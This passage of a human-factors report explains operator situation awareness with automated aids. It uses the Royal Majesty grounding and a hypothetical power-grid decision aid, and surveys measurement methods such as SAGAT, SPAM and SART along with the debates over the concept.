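# Situation awareness when operators work with automated decision support and AI teammates

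## What operators know about the systems they run

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's current knowledge of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means and what will probably happen next. Military pilots used the term first. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, then applied it to air traffic control, power plants, ships and hospitals. This report concerns the awareness of operators, who are responsible for systems that keep changing whether or not anyone acts on them. Engineers call such systems dynamic. For example, a ship drifts and a reactor heats up while the people in charge are still thinking. Many operators now share the work with an aid, which is software that gathers or interprets data, recommends actions or carries them out. An aid can take in more data than a person can, and it does not tire. It also changes what the operator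 looks at and does, and therefore what the operator knows.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston. At 22:25 the next day, in clear weather and a calm sea, it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, with 1,509 people on board. No one was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers had thought they were about 17 miles away, in the deep-water traffic lane to Boston. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces their error to a loose cable.

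The ship's autopilot could follow a programmed track and correct for wind and current, as long as it received true positions from the GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable separated from its connection. The receiver then switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not properly account for wind and current, and a moderate east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship sideways. The NTSB estimated that the current raised by such a wind could carry the ship about 8 miles off course in a day, not counting the force of the wind on its tall sides.

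Almost nothing on the bridge changed when the GPS receiver lost its satellites and switched to dead reckoning. The receiver chirped for one second, then showed two small codes, SOL and DR, on a three-inch-high screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not connected the louder external alarm. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to mark dead-reckoned positions as invalid in the data it sent out. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, and had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark. The radar map on the console therefore kept showing the ship within 200 metres of its track.

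The officers checked their position every hour by plotting the GPS receiver's coordinates on a paper chart, and the chart always agreed with the map because both used the same receiver. They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from a position the autopilot calculated. But after the cable failed, the receiver and the autopilot were both using dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, so the alarm was comparing two estimates made from the same data.

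The crew could have checked the ship's position against Loran-C, an independent radio system with transmitters on land, which showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with a ship that must by then have been many miles off its track. The NTSB concluded that no one was deliberately cross-checking. The depth alarm was set to zero, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 metres. At 3 metres, it might have warned the bridge as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

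At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lane. He couldn't see it because of glare on the water, but he assumed it was the right buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. On the next watch the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He never found the next buoy in the lane, but he told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

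The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours. That matches the length of the whole passage from the pier, but counting from the first loss of the satellite signal gives about 33.5 hours.

### Three levels of awareness

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed the most widely used definition of situation awareness (SA) in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, describes the definition's three levels. At level 1, a person perceives "the elements in the environment" within a given region and period. At level 2, they understand what those elements mean, and at level 3, they project "their status in the near future".

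All three levels went wrong on the Royal Majesty, at different moments. Missing the codes SOL and DR was a failure at level 1. Every watch officer testified that he had not seen them, although the officers were reading coordinates off the same small screen hour after hour. The failure with the red lights was at level 2. The lookouts saw them and the second officer heard the report, but he didn't understand what they meant. The lights stood on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lane, and were not normally visible from it.

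Level 3, projection, is the most instructive. At 16:45 the chief officer told the master that the entrance buoy was about two and a half hours away, based on a distance of 35.25 miles and a speed of 14.1 knots. He did the arithmetic correctly but from the wrong starting point. By bad luck, a buoy then appeared on schedule, which seemed to confirm his false projection.

The distinction is useful in practice because each kind of failure needs a different fix. Larger letters might have helped the officers notice the codes, but they would not have helped a man who already knew about the red lights and did not ask where they were. The levels do not always occur in order, however. The chief officer made his projection first, and it determined what he took the radar target to be.

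### What awareness is not

SA depends on a mental model, which is lasting knowledge of how a system works. SA itself is a situation model, the operator's constantly updated account of the system's current state. In the officers' mental model, a GPS failure was obvious. They had often seen the signal degrade, which they called "chopping". The radar map jumped about, the position alarm usually sounded, and after a few minutes things returned to normal. They had even worked out by trial and error which order to press the buttons in. Their mental model fitted those earlier failures but not this one. Their situation model, in which the ship was in the lane, was also wrong. The faulty mental model made that error harder to notice, because anyone who expects failures to be obvious will take the absence of warning signs to mean that the system is working.

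SA also differs from attention and workload. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats attention and working memory, the small store of things a person can hold in mind at once, as critical limits on how much awareness an operator can form. Operators need attention to form SA, but they can direct it to the wrong place, as the second officer did when he paid plenty of attention to his map. Too much work can also reduce awareness, but this crew lost track of the ship even with good visibility, a quiet sea and an autopilot that did the steering.

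After an accident, people blur the distinction between awareness and decision quality more often than any other. An officer who knows exactly where the ship is may still choose to cut across a shoal to save an hour. The second officer made a smaller mistake of this kind. He knew he had not seen the buoy but did not report it, although the master's standing orders required him to. Poor awareness can also end without harm. In the hour before the grounding, the ship, which drew 19 feet 6 inches, passed unharmed over two other shoals where the water was in places less than 29 feet 4 inches deep. The officer who held that course had no idea of the danger.

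Situation awareness still makes good performance more likely. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which SA predicted performance, but we cannot tell from that count how many studies looked for the link and did not find it. Loss of awareness also cannot explain why a ship ran aground if the grounding is the only evidence that the crew lost awareness. This objection does not apply to the Royal Majesty, because the chart, the testimony and the officers' reports to the master all record what the officers believed before the ship struck.

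### The system, the aid and the division of work

An operator without an aid needs to follow only the system itself. On a ship, this means position, course, speed, the depth of water and other traffic.

Operators have to keep track of the state of an aid as well as the situation it reports on. The officers on the bridge in 1995 needed to know that the receiver was estimating positions instead of measuring them. For AI systems, the National Academies give a longer list of what operators need to know: what the system is doing and is meant to do, whether the data behind its output are valid, how confident it is, whether it can do the task, and what it will do next. Much of this information would also have helped the officers in 1995. Even an operator who knows the sea well can be misled if he or she doesn't understand the aid, because information about the sea then comes through an instrument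 that the operator should doubt but sees no reason to.

The operator must also know which person or system is doing each task. The officers assumed that the autopilot was correcting for wind and current, but after the first hour it was not. They relied on an alarm to verify the ship's position when it could no longer do so. The master relied on his officers' sightings of the buoys, so his awareness could be no better than theirs. Each assumption was understandable, but together they meant that nobody was checking. When the division of work is fixed, an operator can learn it once and keep it as part of a mental model. The National Academies point out that when tasks pass back and forth between a person and an AI system during the work, the person must also keep track of how the division changes.

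*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings that the popular phrase "human in the loop" runs together. A control loop lets a person act on a system, and an information loop keeps the person informed about it. The officers of the Royal Majesty never left the control loop, and the second officer switched to manual steering at once when the ship sheered off course at 22:20. But they had lost the information they needed to make much use of their authority over the helm.

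### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Twelve years before the grounding, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why operators end up in this position. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) deals mainly with process plants, where operators control continuous or batch production, and takes some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defines it more sharply, as a solution that makes the problem larger.

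The argument in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody designed as a job. In practice, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not.

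Operators need skill to take over from an automatic controller, and that skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After monitoring the controller for a long time, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. The timing makes this worse, because operators take over when something is wrong with the process, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

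Operators' knowledge of the process also fades without practice, because people recall best what they use often and build this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have had that practice.

Operators also lose current knowledge of a process when they stop controlling it by hand. A manual operator keeps a running account of the process, made up of predictions and past decisions rather than raw readings. This account is a situation model, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must step in suddenly does not have that time. The master of the Royal Majesty had about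 five minutes. He ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, checked the ship's position and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. People cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. The classic remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty fit that description. A deeper difficulty is that the owner installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

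She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The five-page paper argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment. The grounding supports only part of its argument. The officers' monitoring and their knowledge of the current state both failed much as the paper described, but there is less evidence that they had lost skill. Any of them could easily have read the Loran-C receiver or set the radar to a longer range that night, and the master did the right things as soon as he doubted the map.

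Bainbridge cited some evidence that automation can help operators, and she did not claim that it always harms them. Ephrath and Young found that manual control gave better overall results with a single control loop, but that an autopilot gave better results in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse asked pilots how deeply they had planned ahead. With the autopilot on, pilots reported less planning when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. They reported more planning during an emergency on the aircraft itself, when the autopilot freed them to think. These findings leave open when such support builds an operator's awareness and when it erodes it.

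## Finding out what the operator must know, and measuring whether they know it

To judge whether an aid builds or erodes operators' awareness, evaluators have to list what the operators need to know and then test whether they know it. If the list is wrong, an aid can score well for keeping operators informed about things they could safely ignore.

### From goals to information

Mica Endsley's method for drawing up this list is called goal-directed task analysis. An analyst asks experienced operators what they are trying to achieve, what decisions they have to make, and what they would ideally want to know for each decision. The analyst sorts the answers by the three levels of awareness and asks other operators to correct the result. The analyst avoids discussing the existing screens, because people who picture their screens tend to list whatever is already on them.

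A hypothetical operator runs a regional electricity grid. Her decision aid simulates what would happen if any one line failed, and recommends opening or closing circuit breakers to steer power away from overloaded lines. On a hot afternoon, it recommends opening a breaker at the Northfield substation, which would shift some power from Line 7 to Line 9.

Her overall goal is to keep customers supplied without damaging equipment or endangering anyone. The analyst lists narrower goals under this one, such as keeping every line below the current at which it overheats, protecting repair crews and restoring supply after a fault. To prevent overheating, she must decide whether Line 7 needs relief and which switching action would provide it. When she uses the aid, she must also decide whether to accept its recommendation. The table shows the information she needs for all three decisions.

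| Level | About the grid | About the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1: perceiving | The current on Lines 7 and 9, and the limit of each; which breakers are open; where crews are working | Its mode (recommending only, or also acting); the age of its measurements; its stated confidence |
| 2: understanding | How much room each line has left; how the power would divide after the breaker opened | Whether its data are valid; whether it can handle this kind of situation |
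| 3: projecting | Whether Line 7 will reach its limit as demand rises; whether Line 7 could carry the extra power if Line 9 then failed | What it will do next, and when, if she does nothing |

The right-hand column is easy to leave out, because experienced operators who have never used the aid won't mention it. Suppose the aid has an automatic mode in which it opens the breaker after two minutes unless she objects. If she thinks it is only giving advice, she may take five minutes to telephone the crew near Northfield, and the breaker will already have opened. Or suppose a technician opened another breaker by hand an hour ago, and its faulty sensor still reports it closed. The aid will calculate flows as if that breaker were closed, and it may still report 95% confidence because it calculates its confidence from the same faulty data.

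Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used this kind of analysis to write 91 questions about a simplified aircraft simulator. For a fuel tank, a level 1 question was whether a given pump was on. At level 2, they asked whether the tank's fuel level was rising or falling, which requires knowing the state of several pumps and how they interact. At level 3, they asked whether the tank would pass its limit in the next 30 seconds. Similarly, they asked whether the autopilot was running on the backup flight computer and whether it was about to fail.

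Sorting information into levels takes some judgement. Smith and colleagues classed as comprehension a question about whether a radio session would begin or end within 30 seconds, although it looks more like projection. A tester who wants to claim that an aid harms one particular level should check how the questions were sorted.

### Starting from the physical limits

Goal-directed task analysis depends on what experts can remember or imagine. They can describe decisions they have faced, and perhaps some they fear, but the analysis will not cover an event that nobody foresaw.

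Jens Rasmussen developed the foundations of cognitive work analysis at Denmark's Risø laboratory, and Kim Vicente set out the method in *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999). The analyst first describes the system itself, before considering any particular task. The description runs from the system's purpose, through the physical laws and priorities that govern it and the functions it performs, down to individual pieces of equipment and their locations. The analyst then turns to tasks, the strategies people use for them, the division of work and the skills required.

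For the grid, the description would include that generation has to match demand and losses from moment to moment. If generation falls short, the frequency drops. Power divides among the available lines according to their electrical properties, regardless of the operator's preference, and a line that carries more current gets hotter.

Suppose a faulty software update makes several solar farms cut their output together. None of the experts has seen this happen, so the goal-directed list doesn't include a decision about how to respond to it. The frequency still falls, and power from elsewhere still flows in over lines that may not have the capacity to carry it. An operator who can see generation, demand, frequency and the spare capacity on each line can tell that the grid has lost supply. She can also work out which generators could replace it without overloading a line, before anyone has found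 the cause. An analysis that starts from the physical limits works better for unforeseen events because those limits still apply.

This advantage has limits. A complete description of the grid contains far more than one person can follow, and the laws of physics don't determine which part matters at 16:05. The aid is also software, so no law of electricity determines whether it is in advisory or automatic mode, or what it will recommend next. An analyst can include the aid in the description, but has to learn its behaviour from its designers and from tests. It makes sense to use the physical description to find out what could constrain the operator in any situation, and her goals to decide what she needs at a given moment.

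### Freezing the simulation

A tester can turn the cells of the table into questions. "Is the Northfield breaker open?" tests perception, "Does Line 7 have less room than Line 9?" tests understanding, and "If Line 9 failed now, would Line 7 exceed its limit?" tests projection. A question about the aid might be "If you do nothing, will the aid open the breaker?"

There are several ways to put such questions to an operator. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a paper on trials of new military and other systems, notes that no standard method exists. Salmon's earlier review, *Situation awareness measurement*, found no available technique that was both valid and reliable for military command and control.

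The best-known technique is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. While operators work in a simulator, the tester freezes the simulation at a moment they cannot predict and blanks the displays. The operators answer a set of questions from memory, and then the simulation resumes. The tester marks each answer against the simulator's record. For a question about the future, the tester can run a copy of the simulation forward to find the right answer.

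Smith and colleagues froze a 24-minute simulation twelve times, every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. At each freeze, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six at each level of situation awareness. Some questions were harder than others, so someone who happened to get easy ones would appear more aware. To correct for this, the researchers scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then subtracted the proportion of all participants' answers to that question that were right. If 90% were right, a correct answer scored 0.1 and a wrong one scored −0.9.

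In an invented result for the question about Line 7 exceeding its limit, operators gave 48 right answers out of 60 (80%) without the aid and 36 (60%) with it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the loss of knowledge may be larger, because a person who knows nothing will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, operators knew it about 60% of the time without the aid and only about 20% of the time with it.

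How sure can we be that the difference is real? If 120 different people had each answered once, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.8 × 0.2/60 + 0.6 × 0.4/60) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 36 points, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

But simulators and operators are expensive, so probably twelve operators worked without the aid, another twelve worked with it, and each answered the question at five freezes. Five answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of five people, because one person's answers are related. An operator who understands the grid well tends to be right every time, and one who missed a change at the first freeze may still be wrong at the second for the same reason.

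Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, ρ, between answers from the same person. With five answers each, the 60 answers are equivalent to about 60/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.4, that comes to 23, and the confidence interval widens to run from about −6 to 46 points, so the 48 and 36 right answers are now compatible with the aid having no effect. A simple remedy is to give each operator one score, the share of the five answers that were right, and to compare the twelve scores in one group with the twelve in the other.

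Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, examined 38 papers that related SA to performance. In ten of them, the original researchers had mistakenly treated repeated measurements from the same people as independent.

A real fall in the score counts as a loss only if the operator still needs the information with the aid in place, so the list of requirements has to come first. An operator whose aid reliably reads out breaker positions might stop remembering them without performing any worse, but she still needs the answer to the question about Line 7 to judge the aid's recommendation. For questions about the aid's mode or next action, there is no unaided score to compare against, so the tester has to set an acceptable score in advance.

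SAGAT has two weaknesses. It requires freezing the task, which nobody can do on a real grid, and it makes operators answer from memory when in real work they could look at a screen. Someone who knows where to find a number may reasonably not memorize it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is somewhat reassuring about memory, as it found no support for the idea that SAGAT scores simply reflect working memory.

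### Asking while the work continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while they work, with their displays visible, instead of freezing the task. The tester signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the tester records whether the answer is right and how long it took. An operator who already knows the answer should reply at once. One who knows where to look should take slightly longer, and one who has lost track of the situation should take longest. SPAM therefore measures whether operators know where to find information as well as whether they remember it.

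The delay before an operator accepts a question gives a rough measure of workload. But busy operators put questions off until things calm down, so the tester learns least about the moments when awareness is most at risk. Answering the questions also adds to the operator's workload. And a question about Line 7 may prompt our operator to look at it for the first time in ten minutes and then answer correctly.

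Endsley compared the two methods by how often each detected a difference that the researchers had expected, for example between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 94% of studies and SPAM in 64%. She also checked whether the questions disturbed the work. Six of 15 SPAM studies found that they harmed performance or changed workload, compared with none of 11 SAGAT studies.

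These figures favour SAGAT, though by less than they seem to. The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate analysis of the questions or levels. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%. The count also assumes that the researchers' expectations were correct. If they expected an aid to change awareness and it didn't, a measure that correctly found no change would count as a failure. Endsley was also assessing her own technique. Still, the gap is wide even on the lower figure, and a tester with a simulator has good reason to start with SAGAT. In a live control room, SPAM may be the only practical way to ask questions with right and wrong answers.

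### Ratings, results and sensors

It is much cheaper to ask operators how aware they were. On the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they answer ten questions after the task, each on a seven-point scale. The questions cover the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S, for supply) and their understanding of the situation (U). The tester adds up each group and calculates

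SA = U − (D − S).

Suppose our operator scores 15 for understanding, 18 for demand and 20 for supply, which gives her a SART score of 17. The next day the aid takes over some routine switching, and her demand score falls to 12 while the other two scores stay the same. Her SART score rises to 23, although she knows no more about the grid than before.

Workload and SA affect each other. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that SA fell by about 20% as workload increased among people using unmanned vehicles for an inspection. But SART combines the two in one number, so a tester who wants to know how an aid affects each needs to measure them separately.

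A more basic problem with self-ratings is that people cannot report what they don't know they have missed. The second officer of the Royal Majesty would presumably have rated his understanding highly a few minutes before the ship ran aground. Ratings given after the task can also depend on how it turned out, because operators who did well may assume they knew what was going on.

Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, supports this. Most of the studies she reviewed found no significant correlation between SART and the question-based methods, though a few found moderate correlations. She concluded that self-ratings largely reflect confidence and workload. SPAM and SART also disagreed in a chemical-plant experiment described in a later section. Ratings are still useful as a measure of confidence, because an operator who is wrong is in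 more danger if she is also sure of herself. Testers can identify overconfident operators by asking how sure they are of each answer and comparing that with how often they are right.

Performance measures are harder to dispute. The tester records results that the grid's owner cares about, such as how quickly the operator notices an overload, how many wrong breakers she opens, or how long customers go without power. But these results depend on skill, luck and the quality of the aid as well as on what the operator knows. A good aid can keep the lines within their limits while the operator understands less and less, and the results will not reveal this until the aid fails. One partial solution is to plant an event that only a well-informed operator would handle correctly, such as a recommendation based on the faulty breaker sensor. Planning trials around such events is covered later.

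Sensors are attractive because operators don't have to answer any questions. Eye trackers can record where operators look, how often and for how long. But operators can look at something without noticing it. The officers on the Royal Majesty repeatedly read coordinates off the same screen that displayed the codes SOL and DR. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed studies that compared bodily signals with direct measures of SA. Ten of the studies used SAGAT or a variant, and at least one eye-tracking measure correlated significantly with the scores in only four of those. Researchers who test many eye measures can also expect a few to correlate by chance.

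Smith and colleagues tried to predict freeze-probe scores from six kinds of sensor data recorded at once: eye movements, the brain's electrical activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the brain, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. Their 31 participants, aged 20 to 38, worked on a NASA simulation with four tasks: watching dials and lights, taking over when an autopilot failed, changing radio frequencies and managing fuel. Only seven had flown an aircraft.

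The researchers fitted linear models to four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth. They measured success with Q², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average score. Q² was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. When they shuffled the scores across trials, Q² fell to around −0.25, and none of the 50 models fitted to shuffled scores matched the real ones.

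In a second approach, the researchers made a separate prediction from each of the six sensors and combined them, which raised the figures to 0.21, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.41. Using only EEG and eye tracking gave 0.48 for the total score. The signals evidently contain some information about awareness, but Smith and colleagues say their models may not yet be useful for stepping in during real work.

The results also call for caution because every participant contributed trials both to the data used to fit the model and to the data used to test it. The model could therefore have predicted well partly by detecting bodily traits of the people who usually scored high. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so some test scores shared trials with scores used to fit the model. Shuffling removes both kinds of overlap, which makes the shuffled models easier to beat. Smith and colleagues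 checked their candidate models on participants left out of the fitting, but the Q² figures above are for people whose other trials were used to fit the model. A control room would need either a system that works for an operator on her first shift with it or a calibration period for each person.

### Is "loss of awareness" an explanation?

All of these methods assume that SA is something real that a tester can measure. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel challenged how researchers use such concepts, arguing that "loss of situation awareness" names a failure and is then treated as its cause. This is the circular reasoning already described, in which a grounding is the only evidence for the lost awareness said to have caused it. John Flach had warned of the same circular reasoning in 1995.

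Dekker and Hollnagel also object to "loss of awareness" as a scientific explanation. An explanation should break a phenomenon down into parts that researchers can examine, such as what a person looked at, remembered or expected. In their view, "loss of awareness" replaces one broad term with another that needs just as much explaining. Almost any error fits the description, so no accident could show it to be wrong. Investigators also know in hindsight which of a hundred signals mattered, and can easily describe everything the crew did not know about that signal as something they had lost.

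Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in a 2008 paper defending SA, mental workload and trust in automation as "viable, empirically supported" concepts. They distinguished SA from attention, memory, the choice of what to do, and performance. A researcher can check what an operator believes against the true state of the world, so a claim about SA can turn out to be false. They also argued that the concept is useful for diagnosis. An operator who missed a breaker opening needs a different kind of help from one who saw it but misjudged the effect, or one who is overloaded.

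Endsley's reply, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), also relies on researchers being able to measure SA separately from performance. In her theory, good SA makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the three levels need not occur in order.

Measuring awareness independently avoids the circular reasoning of inferring poor awareness from the mistake it is meant to explain. If a tester freezes the simulation before anything goes wrong and finds that the operator has the wrong breaker position in mind, that evidence of poor awareness doesn't depend on whether she later makes a mistake. The claim that poor awareness leads to mistakes could therefore turn out to be false.

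Writing the list of SAGAT questions before a trial keeps hindsight out of the choice of questions, but it doesn't help with an accident report in which nobody recorded what the operators believed. It also doesn't fully answer Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that the term "situation awareness" explains little. On the Royal Majesty, investigators could establish what the officers believed and why: the map and the chart took their positions from the same failed receiver. Adding that the officers "lost situation awareness" classifies the accident without adding anything about its cause. A SAGAT score also covers only the questions on the list, and writing them in advance cannot show that the answers add up to one thing called awareness.

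The defenders' evidence that SA scores predict performance is weaker than it first appeared. A count of studies in which SA predicted performance, like the one the National Academies cite, depends on what counts as a prediction. According to Bakdash and colleagues, Endsley counted a measure as fully predictive in a study if at least one of its correlations with performance was positive and statistically significant, however many others were not. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. She reasoned, correctly, that not all awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. Knowing a radio frequency, for example, doesn't help anyone manage fuel. But she identified the relevant correlations by their results, so the test could hardly have produced evidence against the theory.

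The effect of this rule is worse in small studies. In the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined, the median study had 24 participants and reported three correlations for each measure. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on a one-sided test, so an average of significant results cannot be much lower than that, even if the true link is weak. If there were no link at all, a study with three independent correlations would have about a 14% chance of at least one significant result, which is enough for a full score under this rule.

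The 38 papers reported 241 correlations in detail, and the filter removed 124. Endsley's filtered results averaged 0.46, while an analysis of all 241 gave 0.29. In 2022 Bakdash and colleagues published a broader meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers. The average was 0.26, and the plausible range for a single correlation was −0.15 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.26 means that measured SA accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, also found a positive association and described it as moderate.

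Measurement error may explain part of the weak correlation. A score based on six yes-or-no questions depends a good deal on luck, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If only half the variation in both the awareness scores and the performance scores were genuine, a true correlation of 0.52 would appear as 0.26. Nobody has good enough evidence on the reliability of SA measures to say how large this effect is. Bakdash and his colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that interventions that improve SA may not meaningfully improve performance. A higher SAGAT score therefore doesn't prove that the grid operator will cope better when a new aid in her control room fails, so whoever introduces the aid also has to test her response to its failure.

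## How routine reliance on an aid weakens awareness

Operators are out of the loop when they no longer follow the system closely enough to detect a failure and take over promptly. A presentation by SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's consulting company, splits this into two difficulties, noticing that something has failed and working out what state the system is in. On the Royal Majesty, nobody on the bridge noticed the failure for a day and a half, but once the master had reason to doubt the map, he worked out the system's state within minutes.

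In 1995 Endsley and Kiris traced this weakened awareness to three causes: operators check the aid less often, they take in information passively instead of working with it, and the automation removes or changes feedback they used to get. The causes can act together, but each needs a different remedy, so a supervisor has to be able to tell them apart.

### Three causes and their signs

In her first weeks with the aid, the grid operator opened the measurements page before accepting a recommendation and compared the aid's figure for Line 7 with the reading from the substation. The two always agreed, and after six months she usually accepts recommendations without this independent check. Her level 1 awareness suffers because a stuck sensor could go unnoticed for hours. Her supervisor can find this change in the software's logs. If she used to take 40 seconds to accept a recommendation and now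 takes four, and no longer opens the measurements page, she is probably not checking. The shorter time alone is weak evidence, since practice also makes people faster.

Passive processing is harder to spot, because the operator may still look at everything. Before she had the aid, she worked out how to relieve Line 7 by comparing several switching actions and predicting the result of each, and she later saw whether she had been right. Now she reads one recommendation and decides whether it looks reasonable. Psychologists have found that people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read, and something similar seems to happen here. She knows the current on each line but has a weaker grasp of what it means (level 2) and where it is heading (level 3). This won't show up in the logs, but a supervisor could ask her at the end of a shift why Line 7 is close to its limit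 and what would happen if Line 9 failed.

An operator can also work as carefully as ever and still know less, because the aid has removed a cue. Suppose the grid operator used to telephone the substation before opening a breaker, and in passing heard which crews were out. The aid now sends the command directly, so she no longer hears about the crews. Nobody had thought of the call as feedback. Level 1 awareness declines first, and the other levels follow because they depend on it. A sign of this problem is that careful operators miss the same things as careless ones.

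The psychologist Donald Norman thought missing feedback was the main fault of automation. In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), he discussed a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the crew had little sign of how much it was correcting. The aircraft then rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before they recovered it. Norman pointed out that a human co-pilot who had to hold the controls that far over would have told the rest of the crew.

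Changed feedback can be as dangerous as missing feedback. SA Technologies lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at an approach speed of 145 knots is only about 850 feet per minute.

### The navigation experiment

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tried to find out which cause was at work. Their participants made decisions in a car-navigation task, most of them with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend a decision. The researchers varied how much control people kept. Some navigated without help, while others received recommendations and chose for themselves. For other participants, the expert system acted on its choice only if they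 agreed, or acted unless they objected. With full automation, it decided and acted without them. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to navigate unaided.

People who had relied on the expert system had poorer situation awareness (SA) than those who had navigated by hand, and they took longer to decide after the system failed. The delay appeared where SA was lowest. Full automation reduced SA the most, while people who had kept some part in the decision lost less of it.

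The loss was at level 2. Participants with automation knew the basic facts about as well as the manual group but understood less of what those facts meant for the trip. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to passive processing, because participants should have known fewer of the facts if they had stopped monitoring or if the automation had hidden information.

This is an argument by elimination. Endsley and Kiris did not observe people's thinking directly, and they claimed only that passive processing was the most likely cause. The penalty they found was also mild, since a slow decision about a route does little harm, although the same delay could matter a great deal on a grid with an overloaded line. The experiment is most useful for showing that understanding can suffer in a laboratory task, long before anyone could have learned to trust the expert system through months of reliable use.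 The result encouraged interest in partial automation, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved.

Handing over a task to automation for a few minutes doesn't always cause trouble, however. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 young adults do three simulated flight tasks at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching gauges and managing fuel. Three groups of six each had one task automated for ten minutes, between ten-minute spells of doing everything by hand, and repeated this cycle four times. A fourth group worked without automation.

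When people took the automated task back, they did it about as well as before, but they had reported only 50% of the small deviations researchers planted in the automated tracking task, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They evidently lost some awareness of the automated task without any lasting harm to their performance. However, each group had only six people, and a ten-minute average can hide poor performance in the first half-minute, when an operator who was out of the loop would probably struggle.

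### The effect of unchanging reliability

The best-known experiment on complacency used the same three tasks. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people do the tracking and fuel management by hand in four 30-minute sessions while an automatic routine monitored the gauges.

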